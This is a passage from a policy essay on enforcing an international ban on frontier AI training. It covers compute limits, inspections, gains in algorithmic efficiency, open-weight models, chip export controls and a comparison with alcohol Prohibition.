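2. A country would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a joint technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction, so nobody could write chips off and then use them in secret.
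3. Before training a model with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it needed. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would have to approve the run in writing.
4. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.
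5. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or spend more than 10<sup>23</sup> on further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
6. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared chips, and countries could demand inspections of suspicious sites.

Smaller training runs would need no approval, and the technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

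The limit on unregistered chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so an unregistered cluster running constantly would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> and about two centuries to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Anyone evading the ban would have to combine many clusters. A thousand could reach 10<sup>26</sup> in ten weeks if they shared the work perfectly, but the chips would cost around $500 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which makes it harder to find by inspection. Records of who bought each chip and employees willing to report their employer would still help, because neither depends on the size of a site.

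Inspectors at a declared site also have to tell whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Features built into the chips could record how they are used, or separate devices could monitor the connections between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks, including these two and interviews with staff, but many of them do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the best technical checks are not yet feasible, but argue that physical access can often replace them. A ban that began soon would therefore need inspectors stationed at data centres.

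Governments and companies have resisted inspections before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that required no visits. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to protect, and the MIRI draft would let a Chinese official check an American company's training code. Inspecting only the largest clusters would reduce this problem but make it easier to cheat with smaller ones.

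The cost of the equipment is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for verification would cost less than $10 billion, and that it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

If both governments wanted verification to work, they could probably check the declared sites well enough, but nobody knows how much they would miss elsewhere. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the plan's team had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain about them.

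### How efficiency erodes a compute limit

A fixed limit on compute allows more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on a common scale and estimated that this efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, in two years. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year. The last column below supposes that a ban slows the improvement to 1.5-fold, a figure chosen only for illustration:

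| Years from now | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

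If the compute needed to train a model with this capability falls sixfold a year, it will drop below MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after about two and a half years. After five years, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reproduce the capability in about nine days. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it would stay above the limit for a little over four years. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, it would stay above the limit for more than eleven.

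The price falls as well. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, calculated that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 34.7 million hours on an H100 and cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Sixfold gains in each of two years would reduce that to $1.9 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

The compute needed to copy a capability may fall even faster than this. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher rate, based on how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones. A commenter objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That is a good reason not to expect sixtyfold gains in general. But if the first developer to reach a dangerous capability used compute inefficiently, an enforcer would have to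 worry about how much less the next one could need.

Some limits may already be too high. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a rule based on 10<sup>26</sup> alone had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, the same as in the Sanders-Casar bill.

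In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described most of its models, not necessarily its strongest, and that the more dangerous capabilities might still need 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. They disagree about how long compute limits will remain useful. If a dangerous model needs only a tenth of the compute regulators think it does, then at sixfold gains a year their limit becomes useless about 15 months sooner than they expect.

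Compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely on further training in reasoning, AI-generated data and distillation, and regulators often leave the compute used for these out of their totals. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, for example, that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The MIRI draft closes part of this gap by counting further training too.

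### Whether a ban would slow the research as well

Supporters of a ban can reply that efficiency improves because researchers run experiments on expensive chips, and companies pay for both the researchers and the chips in the hope of selling better models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models investment in compute as the driver of progress in algorithms, so slower growth in compute also slows that progress. However, the model rules out AI continuing to improve its own software without more chips, which is the case that most worries supporters of a ban.

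Many improvements have needed little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined the methods behind Llama 3 and another open model and estimated how much compute each method took to develop. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step in language models, needed about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about eleven hours. The paper concludes that researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of the methods it examined. A limit on chips would therefore slow this research but not stop it.

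For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. They note that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another invention like that could use up more than a year of a ban's safety margin with almost no warning. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, and would monitor these people through interviews, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers.

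Two superpowers could monitor a few thousand specialists. But if a ban left existing AI models in use, someone could ask one to invent and test a better training method on a small computer. A chip register or interview programme would probably not detect this work.

Legislators would also have to define the forbidden research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count all work by AI companies as capabilities work. They would exempt some safety research and product development, but would rather restrict harmless work by mistake than let dangerous work through. That preference is reasonable if the danger is extinction, but it would end some useful projects and give officials wide discretion over science. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

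Leaving AI research unrestricted now could mean that enforcing a ban later requires more surveillance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, that a ban today would not have to be invasive, because frontier AI needs so many specialised chips. They think that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years. Enforcing a ban would then require governments to monitor ordinary people's computers. Policing a small profession of researchers would do serious harm to academic freedom, but much less harm than monitoring the public would do.

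### Open models and rented chips

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer one for hacking and related skills. These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the true gap may be larger.

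If today's leading companies alone stopped, developers of open models would probably catch up within months and could then move ahead. A ban that covered everyone would stop those developers too and leave them without new frontier models to learn from. The United States has so far been unwilling to restrict open models. Mozilla, which favours open models, reports that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

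Controls on chips can be evaded, as can controls on models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, said that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 would stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions (BIS (2026)).

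Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold for significant compute is equivalent to about 758 H100s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to know how many will comply.

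On Clark's assumptions, 758 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations but only about 19 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. The rule could therefore hold back a Chinese company that wanted to train the largest models, but it would allow many training runs that the MIRI draft would forbid. American officials took four years to close a gap that was never secret, which suggests that a ban would also have gaps for years after it began. Rented chips are easier to find than smuggled ones, however, because data centres keep customer lists and billing records.

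### The comparison with alcohol

People who doubt that a ban on AI would work often mention Prohibition. From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Illegal sales weren't officially recorded, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated consumption from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals and arrests for drunkenness. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its level before Prohibition, then rose to 60% or 70% within several years. It stayed at about that level for a while after repeal, then returned to its pre-Prohibition level within a decade.

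Prohibition therefore reduced drinking by about a third even after smugglers and illegal distillers had adapted, so it was not a complete failure. But it also enriched gangsters and corrupted police forces, and voters eventually decided that its harms outweighed its benefits.

A frontier AI company is much easier to shut down than an illegal distillery. A farmer with sugar, yeast and a still could make whisky in a barn, and a small batch was as useful to a drinker as the same amount from a factory. Nobody can make a small amount of frontier AI with 16 chips. A company needs billions of dollars, a large supply of electricity and many employees who know what they are building. If its shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's do, it also has to publish accounts. It could not continue for long once its bank, electricity supplier and staff all risked prosecution.

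Two of Prohibition's weaknesses could still affect an AI ban. For much of the period, Canadian law allowed distillers to supply American smugglers, and a country outside an AI treaty could similarly host a banned company. Factories could also buy industrial alcohol, which bootleggers diverted and made drinkable. Companies allowed to use chips only to run existing models would be similarly tempted to train new ones.

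Trained models are harder to control than whisky. Drinkers used up what they bought, so bootleggers had to keep producing it and risking arrest, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can make more copies for almost nothing. On this comparison, a ban on building frontier models should work better than Prohibition did, and a ban on possessing open-weight models should work worse.

### The frontier, all progress and released models

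Governments could probably stop frontier training for several years if the United States and China both enforced the ban, because a secret project would have far fewer chips. How long the ban would last depends mainly on how quickly research reduces the computing power needed for training. A limit on computing power would need lowering almost at once if efficiency improved sixfold a year, but it could last for a decade if efficiency improved more slowly.

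Open defiance is more dangerous than secrecy. A country that left the agreement would keep its data centres, and on Clark's assumptions 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two weeks. Economic sanctions would take far longer to have much effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They say destroying existing chips and chip factories would extend the warning time to perhaps a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI.

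Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might require military force. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat of such a strike might deter a weaker country, but it is much less believable against a nuclear power, and the two countries best able to break the ban both have nuclear weapons. Their compliance would depend on each government continuing to believe that superintelligence would kill its own people too.

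No government could stop all progress in AI. People would keep finding better ways to use existing models, and some would improve algorithms at home or in secret. But a strict ban could make progress much slower by ending research salaries, large experiments and open publication.

Released models with open weights are close to impossible to recall. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, and a court can order it to delete the parameters, but nobody can find every copy of a file that people around the world have downloaded. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, many of them open. The MIRI draft would leave these models in circulation and only bar people from improving them with large amounts of further training.

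Enforcers could make such models harder to use on a large scale, since running millions of copies takes many chips. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes limiting the computation used to run models as well as to train them, and verifying both limits with security features in the hardware. These limits would do little about a model that was dangerous even as a single copy on a few chips. To keep a model like that from spreading, a ban would have to begin before anyone released it. Once a company started selling such a model, governments might have only about three months, at the present gap, before anyone could download an equivalent.
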